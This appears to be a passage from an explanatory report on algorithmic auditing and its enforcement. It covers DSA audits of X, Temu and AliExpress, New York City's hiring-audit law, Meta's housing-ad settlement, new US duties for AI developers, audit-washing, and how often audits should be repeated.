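For systemic risks, the auditors mostly checked whether a company had followed a documented process. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, attributes this partly to the lack of settled benchmarks. The Commission has since supplied some in its July 2025 guidelines on protecting children. According to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, most companies now compare their practices with those guidelines. Auditors can also reach firm conclusions when they want to. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running, after the site again refused to introduce site-wide age checks.

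### X changes its auditor

FTI also carried out the first audit of X. The Commission was already investigating how X managed systemic risks, but FTI still reached conclusions on X's duties to manage those risks, and some were negative. In one case, X claimed to have assessed risks related to its use of data but couldn't produce the assessment.

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might eventually disagree with them. It then hired BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where a duty is under investigation. Albert notes that the act doesn't require a company to keep the same auditor, and that some other EU rules require companies to change theirs. So the change alone doesn't prove that X wanted a lenient auditor, though the timing makes it look that way.

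BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 requirements. For 51 of them, BDO's conclusion was positive or positive with comments. Another 14 concerned situations that hadn't arisen during the year, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures. It reached no conclusion on the remaining ten because the Commission was investigating them. BDO argued that it couldn't design adequate tests because it hadn't seen the Commission's reasons. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip duties on this ground.

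The Commission's €120 million fine on X in December 2025 was for breaches of three duties, and BDO had reached no conclusion on any of them. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, describes the evidence:

- X sold "verified" status to users, but its staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application.
- Anyone searching X's advertising archive had to wait three minutes and 20 seconds for a report, even an empty one, because the software was set to check for updates 100 times at two-second intervals.
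- The archive contained only 58% of the ads that a sample of French users had seen.
- By May 2024, X had rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications for data.

An auditor could have timed the archive without knowing anything about the Commission's case. Even if BDO was unsure how long a delay the law allows, it could have reported the three minutes and 20 seconds and left the legal question to the Commission.

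This evidence became public only when a committee of the US House of Representatives released the Commission's decision in January 2026. The Commission itself had issued only a press release. When the campaign group EU DisinfoLab asked why, the Commission said, among other things, that publishing the decision might make companies less willing to cooperate (Alaphilippe 2026, *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*). Unless regulators publish such decisions, outsiders can't compare an auditor's conclusions with what an investigation later found.

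The Commission has since imposed larger fines, of €200 million on the online marketplace Temu in May 2026 and €550 million on its rival AliExpress in July (Jahangir, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026). Neither company had properly assessed the risks of illegal products. The audits had given little warning. AliExpress's first auditor withheld its opinion on risk management, and Temu hadn't published an audit report by December 2025. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's safeguards were also inadequate, partly because Temu often didn't check the safety test reports it demanded from sellers (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act*, 2026).

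Some cases end in commitments rather than a fine. In November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to complain, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). The Commission is also evaluating the whole act and hopes to finish by November 2027.

### Enforcing New York City's hiring law

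New York City's hiring law has the opposite problem. Its criterion is a definite number, the impact ratio, but the city rarely knows which employers should publish it.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the required notices to applicants. Employers that posted neither didn't necessarily break the law, since they largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

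Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Consumer Reports' *New Research* suggests that a company's lawyers might therefore consider it safer to break the audit law than to publish the evidence. If so, the published audits make hiring tools look better than they are.

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one potential violation. His auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were only potential violations, but a difference that large suggests the city's reviewers missed things they could have found.

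DiNapoli said in his summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. He also criticised how the city handled complaints. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law in any case, because an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain. The city has promised to adopt most of his 13 recommendations (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

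The city could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses a covered tool. An employer that posted nothing would then be breaking the law, and inspectors could check a sample of the "no" answers against invoices from companies that sell hiring software.

### Meta's settlement over housing ads

In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta over how Facebook delivered housing ads, and the two sides settled. The complaint concerned the same kind of skewed delivery that Ali and colleagues had measured in 2019. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing ad with the audience eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference.

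In January 2023, the Justice Department announced targets for housing ads. By the end of that year, the mix of sexes among an ad's viewers had to be within 10 percentage points of the mix among people eligible to see it for 91.7% of the ads. The same limit applied to the estimated mix of races for 81% of them. For example, if half the eligible audience were women, an ad whose viewers were 42% women would be within the limit, but one with 38% would not. An outside firm, Guidehouse, would verify the results, and a court would oversee the agreement until June 2026.

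This arrangement avoids several weaknesses of the other two. The criterion is a number that Meta can't reinterpret, the agreement clearly applies to Meta, and a judge can enforce it. Outsiders can also test the result by buying ads.

A team that included Imana and Korolova did this in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They found that Meta's system reduced the differences between the audiences but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

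They also found weaknesses in the targets themselves. The settlement counts how many times Facebook shows an ad, not how many people see it. Suppose Facebook shows an ad once each to 5,000 men and twice each to 2,500 women. Both groups count as 5,000 showings, so there is no difference by the settlement's measure, although twice as many men as women saw the ad. Meta could also meet the target by showing an ad to fewer men without showing it to any more women. Guidehouse could therefore correctly confirm that Meta had met its targets even if women had gained nothing. A better measure would be the number of different people in each group who see an ad.

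### New duties and promises for AI developers

Newer schemes in Illinois and California concern companies that develop advanced AI. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of large developers from 2028. It goes further than California's laws, which regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. But the European reports suggest a yearly audit may reveal little if developers can supply the definitions and replace an auditor who disagrees.

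The other scheme is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). A company that broke the accord would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. Outsiders could hold the companies to it more easily if each published its auditor's full report, including any access the company had refused the auditor.

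### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak audit to make a company look accountable or to discourage closer scrutiny. The employer that described an impact ratio of 0.90 as "free of gender bias" was doing this. A company can also do it with an honest report, by quoting the "positive" conclusions and leaving out the duties its auditor didn't test.

Critics worry that a weak audit can be worse than none. A regulator may assume the system has been properly checked and turn its attention elsewhere, and a court may treat the company as having taken reasonable care.

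Defenders reply that even weak audits create records that other people can use. EY barely questioned Facebook's definitions in its audit of the company, but it did publish them. Holznagel learned from the audit that Facebook allows itself 72 hours to handle certain complaints "without undue delay", and that it treats users as "frequently" posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year, then blocks them for 24 hours. He considers this surprisingly lenient, and a regulator or campaigner can now argue for a stricter rule. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues could calculate how much missing data might change the published impact ratios only because auditors had reported the number of applicants whose sex or race was unknown.

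The defenders are right about reports that contain facts, but a bare verdict such as "we inspected a submission and found it satisfactory" gives other people little to work with. A reader could do much more with "we sent 200 reports from new accounts, and 188 received a confirmation within a minute". Lawmakers could encourage reports like this by giving a company legal credit for an audit only if the published report contains enough detail for somebody else to check the main result.

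Auditors can also limit who may rely on their work. BDO's report is intended only for X and its regulators, and BDO accepts no responsibility to anyone else unless it agrees to in writing. X's users can read the report, but they would probably struggle to hold BDO responsible for careless work.

### When to audit again

Both the Digital Services Act and New York's law require an audit at least once a year. The European rules add that the period each audit covers must begin no later than the end of the previous one, so a company can't leave a bad month unaudited.

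A yearly audit suits a system that changes slowly. An employer that retrains its hiring tool every week should instead have the auditor check the process that produces new versions and test a random sample of those versions during the year.

Some events should prompt a new audit whatever the date, including a new model or cut-off, use of the tool for a different kind of job, a marked change in who applies, and a credible complaint about a problem the auditor's tests would have missed. The report should list these events in advance, or the employer will be tempted to decide that each change was too small to count.

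The employer can monitor the results between audits, but it should expect some false alarms. Suppose the tool selects 50% of men and 45% of women in the long run, an impact ratio of 0.9, and 200 of each apply every month. The ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance in about 13% of months. An employer that commissioned a new audit each time would have a more than 80% chance of paying for at least one unnecessary audit a year. Checking the pooled results every three months would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 3% per check, but the employer might take three months to notice a real fault.
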